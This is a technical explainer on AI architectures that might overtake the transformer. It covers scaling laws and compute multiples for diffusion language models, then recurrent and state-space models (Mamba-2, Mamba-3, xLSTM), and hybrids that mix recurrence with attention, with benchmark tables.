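# Present-day AI approaches that trail transformers but might overtake them

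## What would it mean for another approach to overtake the transformer?

The transformer, the T in ChatGPT, is the neural-network design behind most leading AI systems. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and most chatbots since then have used it to read and write text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses data to adjust them until the program does its task well.

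Several other approaches trail the transformer today. Recurrent and state-space models read text step by step and keep a memory of fixed size. Diffusion language models write many words at once by filling in a masked passage. World models learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, programs, search or proof checking. Any of these might overtake the transformer, but they compete with different parts of it. An approach can also lead on one measure for years while lagging on another.

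### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the transformer again. A language model that writes this way, one token at a time from left to right, is called autoregressive.

Training rewards a network for predicting the next token well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The network sees the first three words, and its error on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word, which is 1.39 for a probability of 25% and 0.69 for 50%. The average error over all tokens is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's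 own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. The typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then past 45%.

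Attention is the step at which tokens draw information from one another. Take "it" in the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big". For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. It multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each token up to that point, which yields one score per token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

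wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here i is the token being updated, j is the token it is compared with, m runs over all the tokens up to i, and d is the length of the query and key lists. The output for "it" is the weighted sum of all the values, so a large weight on "trophy" carries information about the trophy into the network's representation of "it". A transformer repeats this in many layers, and between rounds it passes each token separately through a simpler block of calculations.

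Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2 comparisons. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work, from about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a limit of one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and plain attention over a text that long would take about 500 billion comparisons each time. Engineers have ways to skip many of these comparisons, so a commercial model may do fewer. On short texts the growth matters little, because most of the work is in the rest of the network, where it grows only in proportion to length. A recurrent model does the same amount of work at each step however much text came before, but it has to compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

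### Measuring how far behind an approach is

A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's loss as a function of training compute, data or size. Researchers count compute in FLOPs, which are individual arithmetic operations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb that puts a training run's compute at about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The rule omits the operations attention uses to compare tokens. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found it too coarse for comparing different designs, even on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and counted all the operations instead.

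To fit such a law, they trained seven to ten model sizes at each of five compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and took the loss at the best size for each budget. They did this for autoregressive models and for nine kinds of diffusion model, training about 1,700 models in total. The best autoregressive results follow the curve L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618), where L is the loss and C is the budget. The scaling exponent, −0.0618, implies that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 13%.

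The compute multiple is how many times more training compute one approach needs than another to reach the same loss. At 10²⁰ FLOPs the plainest diffusion model in the study has a fitted loss of about 2.78. The autoregressive models get there with roughly 8×10¹⁸ FLOPs. Dividing the one budget by the other gives a multiple of 12.8. (Other diffusion designs in the study come closer.)

A compute multiple describes the gap at one scale, and the scaling exponents determine how that gap changes at larger scales. If the exponents were equal, the newcomer would need 12.8 times the compute at every scale and would never catch up by growing. If the newcomer's exponent were steeper, its disadvantage would shrink as compute budgets rose. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore compares both exponents and constant factors against the autoregressive curve. Wang and colleagues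 found a slightly steeper exponent for the plain diffusion model, −0.0659, but they decline to project the curves beyond their data because a little noise in an exponent would greatly change the result.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on progressively simpler imitations of natural language and saw the exponents shift, so two exponents are comparable only if both come from the same data. They also stress that text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no amount of compute removes. A fit that leaves out this floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Wang and colleagues leave the floor out to keep their numbers comparable with earlier work.

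More compute and more research can both lower the loss. Returns to research effort are how much AI software improves for a given increase in cumulative research work. Suppose a group has put 100 person-years into an approach, puts in another 100, and then needs only a quarter of the compute to reach the same loss. Software performance has doubled twice while cumulative research doubled once. Forecasters call this ratio r, and here it is 2. Young approaches have one advantage, because doubling 100 person-years of work takes far less effort than doubling what thousands of people have put into transformers since 2017. But a young approach still has to improve faster than the transformer does in the meantime.

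One worry is that the easy discoveries are made first. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds that fields also gain researchers over time, which tends to keep the interval between advances about constant. This addresses the pace of advances, but if a growing workforce produces them at a constant rate, each researcher is producing less and the returns to effort are still falling.

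### What a successor might replace

A successor could replace any of four parts of a transformer-based assistant: the attention layer, the next-token training objective, the kind of thing the network learns, or the system that engineers build around it.

Recurrent and state-space models replace the transformer's attention layers. Everything else can stay the same, so the network still takes text as input and learns by predicting the next token. Hybrid models replace only some of the attention layers.

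Diffusion language models change the training objective. During training, the network receives text with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to fill them all in at once. To generate text, it starts from a fully masked passage and reveals tokens over several rounds, usually beginning with those it predicts most confidently. This requires no new layers, and every model that Wang and colleagues trained, diffusion or autoregressive, is a transformer in the style of LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. Nearly all large diffusion language models now also generate text in short blocks, commonly of 4 to 32 tokens. They write the blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each one, so they are still partly autoregressive.

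A language model learns which text tends to follow which text, whereas a world model learns how an environment responds to actions, so that an agent can try out a plan before acting on it. Google's Genie 4 is a recent commercial example. Its users can alter a generated world, with sound, while they move through it, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest.

Neurosymbolic systems change little or nothing in the network itself and instead change what surrounds it. For instance, a proof checker can reject every invalid step that the network proposes. Ordinary assistants also depend heavily on what surrounds the network. According to Raschka, pre-training on text gives the model knowledge, and post-training (further training, much of it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers) lets the model access it. In his account, the harness, which is the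 software that runs the model as an agent, then lets the model apply that knowledge.

Two well-known sceptics of language models disagree about how much would have to be replaced. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the first AI of general human ability may come from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else. LeCun's view suggests a successor that is still a neural network but learns something different, whereas Marcus's suggests a system with other components as well.

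These replacements can be combined. A laboratory could train a state-space network by diffusion, or put a world model inside a larger system with explicit search. Many world models are built from transformer layers, including Google's first Genie, from 2024. If a diffusion language model or a world model took the lead, it could easily still be a transformer, and would have replaced next-token prediction or learning from text instead. Only the attempts to replace attention could displace the transformer itself.

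### Crossovers on different measures

A crossover is the point at which a trailing approach passes the leader on a stated measure, and its date depends heavily on which measure is used.

At equal training compute, a new approach overtakes the transformer when its compute multiple falls below one. Researchers like this test because they can control it, training both models on the same data with the same compute and comparing the loss. But they can usually afford to run it only at small scale. Wang and colleagues fitted their curves to training runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, many of them far less, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The gap is up to a millionfold, and a lead at small scale may not hold at the larger one.

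An approach could also overtake transformers on running cost. Wang and colleagues cite open diffusion language models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of comparable accuracy, and commercial systems reported to be up to ten times as fast. Diffusion may therefore already be ahead on speed while it is well behind on training compute. Which matters more depends on how much a model is used, because a developer pays for training once and for running at every request. Suppose a newcomer costs four times as much to train and, being 2.5 times as fast, 40% as much to run. It is cheaper overall once the incumbent's lifetime running cost exceeds five times its training cost. Developers already make a similar trade when they train a small transformer for longer than is efficient so that they can have a model that is cheap to run. For recurrent models, the length of the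 text also matters. Their advantage over plain attention grows with length, so they could win on very long documents while still losing on short questions.

The order can also differ on a particular task, because loss predicts task performance only loosely. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with an index of general capability that Anthropic adapted from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149, while GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, and scores only 137. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference, since it can greatly raise capability without changing the pretraining loss. The blogger thezvi interprets OpenAI's curve similarly in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that pretraining changed little in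 the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and that nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

A new design with a lower loss than the transformer's would still need years of accumulated post-training technique to carry over to it before it won on tasks. But a system with an ordinary network and a good proof checker might win at formal mathematics without any advantage in loss. Scaling up also takes time. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that gap to scaling up. The essay predicts that a future successor will be quicker because the computing capacity now exists. That seems right about hardware, but it is less clear that the post-training methods would transfer as fast.

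### The frontier in late 2026 and what its builders disclose

Three American companies make the most advanced models, and the lead among them can change within two weeks. According to TecAdmin's list for November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released three Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Before Astra appeared, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite score, with 65 points, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. OpenAI reports that Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost.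 FORSMILE repeats this result but warns that OpenAI chose the conditions.

All of these are closed-weight models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its layers, but outsiders studying a closed one depend on what its developer chooses to publish. Developers have lately published more than usual. OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on the model's data and training, as well as long evaluations of biological, cyber and self-improvement risk.

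However, one cannot tell from a loss curve which layers produced it. Pachocki describes modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. This describes the objective, and it applies equally well to a plain transformer, a hybrid or a recurrent model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) pieces together a similar account from public hints but does not claim to know that it is true. In this account, OpenAI fixed its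 pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then scaled up on spare compute. A change of architecture could also speed up the fall in loss, and the published numbers do not rule one out.

Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. That plot would show how much of OpenAI's gains came from more compute and how much from better software, but it would not distinguish a new kind of layer from a better data mix. Unless a developer discloses its architecture, outsiders cannot be sure that the leading model is still a plain transformer, so another approach could overtake the transformer inside a closed laboratory well before anyone else knew.

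## How do recurrent and state-space models work, and where do they fall short?

Recurrent and state-space models replace attention with a fixed-size memory. This lets them process long texts with much less computation, but it also puts a hard limit on how much detail they can recover from those texts.

### The plain recurrence

The simplest recurrent model keeps a list of N numbers, h, as its memory. At each token it computes

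hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, hₜ₋₁ is the memory after the previous token, and yₜ is the output that the rest of the network uses. Training sets the matrices A, B and C.

If the memory holds 128 numbers, A has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, and multiplying the old memory by A takes 16,384 multiplications for each token. A text twice as long therefore takes twice as much computation, whereas with plain attention it would take about four times as much. A transformer also has to store a key and a value for each earlier token (the KV cache), while the recurrent model stores only its 128 numbers.

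The plain version's weakness is that A is the same at every step. If A multiplies some number in the memory by 0.9 each time, less than 0.003% of that number is left after 100 tokens. If it multiplies by 1.1, the number grows almost 14,000-fold. Either way, the network cannot keep a character's name for a thousand tokens while dropping a comma immediately.

### Letting each token decide what to keep

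Mamba, a family of models that Albert Gu and Tri Dao began, solves this by computing the update from the token itself. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the rule used by its second version, Mamba-2, as

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ, with αₜ = exp(Δₜ A)

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

In this version xₜ is a single number, one channel of the token's representation, and A is a negative number, so αₜ always lies between 0 and 1. For each token, the network computes a step size Δₜ and the lists Bₜ and Cₜ. It then shrinks the old memory by αₜ, adds the new input along Bₜ, and reads out a result along Cₜ. If A = −1, the network might give a comma Δₜ = 0.01, which keeps 99% of the memory and adds almost nothing. It might give the start of a new document Δₜ = 3, which erases 95% of the memory and gives the new token a large weight. Researchers call these models selective because how much memory they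 keep depends on the token.

The term "state space" comes from control engineering, where the same kind of equation describes a physical system that changes continuously. Δ is the time between two readings of the system, so a token with a large Δ acts as though a long time had passed.

Mamba trains quickly because its update is linear in the memory. Two successive updates, "multiply by α₁ and add u₁" and "multiply by α₂ and add u₂", combine into a single update of the same form, "multiply by α₁α₂ and add α₂u₁ + u₂". A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, processing 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. A nonlinear recurrent network, such as the older LSTM, cannot merge its updates this way and has to process the text one token at a time.

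### Linear attention and the delta rule

Linear attention reaches almost the same design from the transformer's side. In ordinary attention, the exponential in the weight formula forces the network to compare each new query with every stored key. If the exponential goes and the weight is simply the product of query and key, the sum over past tokens can be computed in advance. The network keeps one matrix M and adds each key-value pair to it:

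Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

The product vₜ kₜᵀ is a matrix of the products of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. Reading the memory with a query gives M q = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q), the sum of all stored values weighted by how well their keys match the query. Mamba-2 works the same way. Each head processes many channels together, so its memory is a matrix, with Bₜ as the key, xₜ as the value and Cₜ as the query. The main difference is that Mamba-2 multiplies old entries by αₜ at each step, so they fade.

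Adding is a poor way to update a fact. Suppose a text says that a meeting is in room 3 and later moves it to room 8, and the network stores both under the same key, of length one. Reading that key returns 3 + 8 = 11. The delta rule fixes this by first looking up what the memory already returns for the key and then writing only the difference:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + ηₜ (vₜ − Mₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

With the write strength ηₜ at 1, the second write adds 8 − 3 = 5, and the key now returns 8. The write doesn't change values stored under keys at right angles to this one, but it slightly shifts those under overlapping keys, so the rule reduces interference without removing it. Gated DeltaNet, the strongest earlier rival of Mamba-3, combines this rule with a fading factor like Mamba-2's.

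### What a fixed memory cannot hold

A 128-by-128 matrix can store exact values for at most 128 independent keys. With two-dimensional keys, for example, if (1, 0) returns 5 and (0, 1) returns 7, then (1, 1) has to return 12, whatever value the text paired with it, because it is the sum of the other two keys. With 128 dimensions, the first 128 independent keys can each have any value, but every further key is a combination of those, so its value is already fixed.

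In practice, interference becomes a problem earlier. Keys that point in random directions in 128 dimensions overlap by about 0.09 on average (1/√128). If a network adds 128 such pairs together, the combined interference is about as large as the value being read.

Attention does not have this limit. If all keys have length one, a query that equals a stored key matches it better than any other key, and the exponential can turn even a small advantage into almost all of the weight. So the number of distinct keys can far exceed 128, but storing them takes more memory. With 128 numbers for each key and value, the transformer's cache reaches the matrix's 16,384 numbers after 64 tokens and holds 256 million after a million tokens.

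Changing the read-out rule can help only up to a point. At 16 bits per number, the matrix holds 262,144 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so no method could recover more than about 16,800 random tokens. A real network has many such matrices, and real text is much more predictable than random tokens, so the practical limit is far higher. But with any fixed-size memory, beyond some length, two different texts must produce the same memory state, and the model cannot then copy both correctly. Exact strings such as phone numbers and variable names are most at risk, because a summary of them is useless.

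The limit shows up in trained models, most clearly on tasks that need precise lookup. Lahoti and colleagues trained a transformer and several recurrent models, all with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data. On SWDE and FDA, which test extracting details from loosely structured documents, the transformer scored 48.9% and 58.4%, while Mamba-2 scored 30.7% and 23.7%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the transformer led by only about three points, and on DROP, which requires reasoning over a paragraph, Mamba-2 was slightly ahead.

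### Tasks that reward a running state

Other tasks favour recurrence. One is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A model that reads the string one token at a time needs only one bit of memory, which it flips at every 1. Mamba-2 cannot flip the bit because its αₜ is always positive. It can weaken an earlier token's contribution but never reverse it.

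A negative or rotating update solves the parity problem. If the memory rotates by 180 degrees at every 1 and stays unchanged at every 0, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes it from +1 to −1, −1, +1 and −1, indicating an odd number of 1s. The delta rule can do the same if its write strength η can reach 2, because a write at that strength reverses the sign of whatever the memory held along that key.

Harder versions, such as tracking five cups as a magician shuffles them, require applying each swap to the result of the previous one, and the order of the swaps matters. Rotations in a plane give the same result in any order, so a single layer that only rotates pairs of numbers cannot track the cups.

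*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) makes the comparison more general by listing the complexity classes that William Merrill and colleagues worked out for each design. Transformers fall in TC⁰, the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, because a transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is. Linear recurrent models fall in PNC¹, where the depth can grow roughly with the logarithm of the length. Nonlinear recurrent networks reach L or P, depending on their memory, because they perform one more sequential step for each token. These classes limit what each design can compute in principle, and the ordering is strict only if the classes differ, as most theorists believe. Parity is in TC⁰, so a transformer can solve it with a parallel method, although it may not learn one that works on longer strings.

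The same property therefore makes linear models easy to train in parallel but unable to solve the most sequential problems. Transformers can get around this limit by writing out their reasoning, as reasoning models routinely do. The whole network runs again for each token, and the model can record the current position of the cups in the text. So recurrence has its clearest advantage when a model has to track something without writing it down, or when the written record would be too long to be practical.

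### Mamba-3

Lahoti and colleagues, including Gu and Dao, released Mamba-3 in March 2026. They started from the observation that when Mamba generates text, most of the graphics chip sits idle, waiting for data. The chip performs about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves in and out of memory, while an Nvidia H100 can sustain about 295 per byte on large matrix multiplications.

The first of three changes to the layer lets each update use the previous token's input as well as the current one:

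hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + βₜ Bₜ₋₁ xₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

with βₜ = (1 − λₜ) Δₜ αₜ and γₜ = λₜ Δₜ, where the network chooses λₜ between 0 and 1 for each token. Setting λₜ to 1 gives back Mamba-2. The new term comes from a more accurate way of converting the continuous equation into steps. In practice, together with small learned offsets to B and C, it allowed the team to remove a separate component that mixes neighbouring tokens, which most earlier recurrent designs had needed.

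The second change makes the memory complex-valued, so that each pair of numbers can rotate by an angle that depends on the token. Parity requires this rotation. The team trained small models on short sequences, tested them on longer ones, and scaled the scores so that guessing gets about zero. On parity, Mamba-3 scored 100% and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%. On modular arithmetic with brackets, Mamba-3 scored 87.8%, Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, and Gated DeltaNet, with its write strength allowed to reverse signs, scored 93.5%.

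The third change, called multi-input, multi-output (MIMO), lets each update write and read four vectors, where Mamba-2 uses one. The memory stays the same size, so the chip moves hardly any more data, but it does up to four times as much arithmetic, using units that would otherwise be idle.

For the language tests the team trained models of 180 million, 440 million, 880 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in passages of about 2,000 tokens. The baselines were a transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Average accuracy covers seven standard tests of common sense, science questions and word prediction. At the largest size the results were:

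| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | Perplexity | Average accuracy | SWDE extraction | FDA extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 58.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% | 32.7% | 28.3% |
| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4% | 28.5% | 23.4% |
| Mamba-3 with MIMO | 10.24 | 57.6% | 36.3% | 29.3% |

Mamba-3 outperformed the transformer on general prediction but did much worse on extraction. MIMO narrowed the gap on extraction without enlarging the memory.

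When the results are converted back into loss, Mamba-3 with MIMO leads the transformer by 0.026 at 180 million parameters, 0.024 at 440 million, 0.028 at 880 million and 0.026 at 1.5 billion. The lead hardly changes over this eightfold range of sizes. If that held at larger scales, Mamba-3 would keep a small lead on this measure, but nothing in these runs suggests that the lead grows.

The lead is also at equal parameters and data, not equal training cost. With the scaling exponent that Wang and colleagues fitted for autoregressive transformers, a 1.1% lower loss is worth about 20% more compute, though this conversion is rough because the exponent comes from other data. The team's blog post, *Mamba-3 Part 1*, gives timings for reading a batch of 2,048-token texts, which is close to the forward half of a training step. Llama-3.2-1B, a somewhat smaller transformer running on heavily optimised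 software, took 1.08 seconds, Mamba-3 took 2.02 and the MIMO version 2.42. Software for recurrent layers is much less mature and may catch up, but on present hardware, a developer who cared only about training cost on short texts would probably still choose the transformer.

The order reverses for generating text. In the same benchmark, each model read a prompt and then wrote the same number of tokens, for 128 requests at once on a single H100. At 512 tokens, Llama took 4.45 seconds and Mamba-3 took 4.39. At 4,096 tokens, Llama took 58.6 seconds and Mamba-3 took 35.1. At 16,384 tokens, Llama took 976.5 seconds and Mamba-3 took 140.6, making Mamba-3 about seven times as fast. MIMO added only about 8% to Mamba-3's time at that length.

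Given the memory limit, the team predicts in its blog post that developers will mostly use linear layers alongside full attention, at least for language. Lahoti and colleagues tested such a mix by replacing every sixth Mamba-3 layer with attention. The mixed model scored 58.5% on SWDE and 65.9% on FDA, above the pure transformer on both. Large models such as Kimi Linear already combine the two kinds of layer.

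### Recurrent models and transformers at equal compute

Mamba-3 was compared only at sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest controlled study of a pure recurrent model is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025). It compares 292 transformers in the style of Llama 2 with 380 xLSTM models at equal training compute. The models have between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the compute budgets range from 2.8×10¹⁸ to 8.5×10²² FLOPs. xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM, and the version in this study is built from layers with a matrix memory. These layers are similar to linear attention, with gates that control how much of the old memory fades and how much new information is written.

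At every compute budget, xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer. The proposed explanation is that each xLSTM layer needed less compute, so the same budget allowed a larger model. Among the best models of each kind at each budget, loss depended on the number of parameters in nearly the same way for both designs. Most of these runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes up a substantial share of the transformer's compute. At 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget was much smaller, while the best xLSTM was about the same size.

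This explanation also suggests that the advantage would shrink on shorter passages, or against a transformer whose attention skips many comparisons to save compute. Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM only with transformers that use full attention in every layer. They measured loss but not performance on tasks, so the study doesn't show how xLSTM handles lookup problems, where a fixed memory does worst. Several of them are affiliated with NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. None of this makes the result wrong, but it covers only loss per FLOP against an older kind of transformer.

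As expected, xLSTM was faster. After a 16,000-token prompt, it produced its first token 30 to 50% sooner than a transformer of the same size, and the largest xLSTM then took less time per token than the smallest transformer. The tests used a single chip and ran one request at a time.

The largest run used 8.5×10²² FLOPs and would have to grow more than a thousandfold to reach 10²⁶. Applying the result at that scale is a long extrapolation, though much shorter than the one the diffusion studies require.

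### Training a recurrent network without running it

Mamba-3 and the matrix layers of xLSTM both keep their updates linear so that training can run in parallel. Nonlinear recurrent networks could in principle do more, but they are usually trained with backpropagation through time, which runs the network over the whole text and then sends the error back through every step. This is slow, and the error signal tends to vanish or explode along the way.

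*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (June 2026) describes a method that avoids both problems. A transformer called the encoder compresses the text so far into a memory of fixed size. A second transformer, the decoder, predicts the following text from that memory, so the encoder learns to keep what will matter later. The recurrent network then learns to produce the encoder's memory at the next token, given its memory at the current token and the next token itself. During this training, no step depends on the network's own earlier output, so all the steps can run at the same time.

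Small errors build up once the network runs on its own memory. A short second phase corrects this by letting the network run freely and training it to return toward the encoder's memories. On the main language test, the loss was about 2.5 after the first phase alone, 2.0 with only the second phase, and 0.5 with both. The second phase took 300 training steps after 150,000 in the first.

As the networks grew, the recurrent network's loss fell smoothly, and the network came closer to its teacher, the encoder. One would hope to see this trend in an approach that could catch up.

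However, the models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in very simple language, and read it one character at a time. Each training run used one graphics chip for at most two days, and by default the encoder saw only 256 characters of context, around 50 words. Predicting such simple text requires little memory. The teacher is also a transformer that has to compress the past into a fixed-size memory, which limits the student to a lower level of performance than an ordinary transformer with a full cache would. The network's progress toward its teacher therefore does not show that it is catching up with the transformers people use.

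Two of the experiments test the limits of recurrence more directly. On a task that required tracking the top of a stack as items were added and removed, the teacher did better at the lengths used in training, but the recurrent network did much better on longer sequences. In a separate test, encoders that trained for longer reached the same loss with less memory. Longer training would therefore ease the fixed-memory limit for ordinary text, where much of the past is predictable or irrelevant. It would not help with arbitrary strings, and the only one of five synthetic tasks whose harder versions the method failed to solve was recalling arbitrary key-value pairs.

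## Have models that mix recurrence with attention reached the frontier?

Kimi K3, a hybrid, was the strongest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, but it trailed the best closed models. Hybrids work because a few attention layers are enough to recall arbitrary strings, the task that a fixed-size memory does worst.

### Why a few attention layers are enough

Suppose a document mentions that Anna's extension is 4471 and, 50,000 tokens later, someone asks for it. In a pure recurrent model, some layer has to carry those digits through all the text in between. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers can drop them, because one attention layer still holds a key and a value for each digit. That layer finds the digits with a query and adds them to the representation of the current token. Each layer of a modern network adds to that representation without overwriting it, so every later layer can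 use the digits too. The attention cache grows with the text, but if only one layer in four uses attention, the cache is a quarter of the size it would be if every layer did.

Some questions need more than one lookup. If a text states that Anna reports to Ben and, elsewhere, that Ben works in Lyon, finding the city where Anna's manager works means looking up Anna to get Ben, then looking up Ben. A single attention layer cannot do both, because the second query depends on the result of the first. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a version of this limit. In a block with only one attention layer, chaining lookups requires a recurrent memory that grows at least with the square root of the problem's size, however many recurrent layers the block has. Large hybrids contain many such blocks, and a reasoning model can write "Ben" down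 and look him up at the next token, so the limit is less strict in practice. But a hybrid has fewer chances to chain lookups than a transformer of the same depth.

### Alternating layers or mixing inside them

Developers can alternate attention layers with recurrent layers or combine both in one layer. An attention layer normally runs several smaller attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In a combined layer, some heads use attention, others use a recurrent update, and the layer joins their outputs. Most large hybrids alternate layers, which is simpler to build.

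Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, compared the two at Meta. They built models of about 1 billion parameters from the attention layers of Llama 3.2 and the recurrent layers of Mamba-2, and trained them on passages of 8,000 tokens. The alternating hybrid had 2 attention layers and 11 Mamba-2 layers. The mixed hybrid had 2 layers with both kinds of head and 11 of plain Mamba-2. They also tested sliding-window attention, in which most layers look back only a few hundred tokens. The results at an equal training budget of 4.5×10²⁰ FLOPs were:

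| Model | Training tokens | Loss | Average accuracy | Memory for an 8,000-token text (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60 billion | 2.750 | 52.0% | 256 |
| Sliding window | 71 billion | 2.724 | 53.8% | 63 |
| Mamba-2 | 73 billion | 2.736 | 53.5% | 13 |
| Alternating hybrid | 73 billion | 2.716 | 54.0% | 43 |
| Mixed hybrid | 72 billion | 2.709 | 54.9% | 38 |

By the same rough conversion as for Mamba-3, the mixed hybrid's lead over the transformer is equivalent to a little over a quarter more compute. Part of the lead comes from layers that need less compute, which let the hybrids train on about 20% more text with the same total. The hybrids also led when every model trained on the same 60 billion tokens, with losses of 2.735 for the alternating hybrid and 2.728 for the mixed one.

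The comparison depends on which transformer is used, though. In a separate test on the same 60 billion tokens, a transformer with differential attention, which computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other to cancel noise, reached 2.727. Improving the attention layer therefore helped as much as switching to a hybrid. But differential attention still compares every pair of tokens, so it gives none of the hybrid's savings.

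The two attention layers repaired recall. After fine-tuning on TriviaQA, the transformer scored 51.9, Mamba-2 36.5 and the alternating hybrid 51.7. On summaries of long government reports, the scores were 20.6, 13.1 and 19.6, in the same order. Bae and colleagues also hid a random seven-digit number in texts of up to 14,000 tokens and asked the models to retrieve it. The hybrids could find it at about 1.5 times the length they had trained on, while the transformer's accuracy fell to almost zero past 8,000 tokens. That failure comes from how the transformer encodes positions, and developers routinely fix it by training on longer texts, so I would not read much into the transformer's score.

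Among the alternating designs, more attention gave better predictions. Equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers produced the lowest loss, 2.725 on the same data, and even one attention layer out of 13 (2.741) beat both pure models. The team recommends making about one layer in six an attention layer, as a compromise between loss and speed. A hybrid with an attention layer first did worse than either pure model. Early attention layers spread their weight almost evenly over all tokens, which the team suspects interferes with Mamba's focus on nearby text. When the researchers had a network learn its own mix, the result had more Mamba in the early layers and more attention in the middle.

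Bae and colleagues trained no model larger than 3 billion parameters. Their main compute budget is less than 1/200,000 of 10²⁶ FLOPs. They are optimistic that the advantage will last, but they call validation at scale the crucial next step.

### MiniMax goes back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax had already tried hybrids at much larger scale. Its MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters but uses only about 46 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks, or experts. Its layers interleave full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. In 2025 MiniMax built a reasoning model on top of it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that this model needs a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek's R1 uses to write 100,000 tokens.

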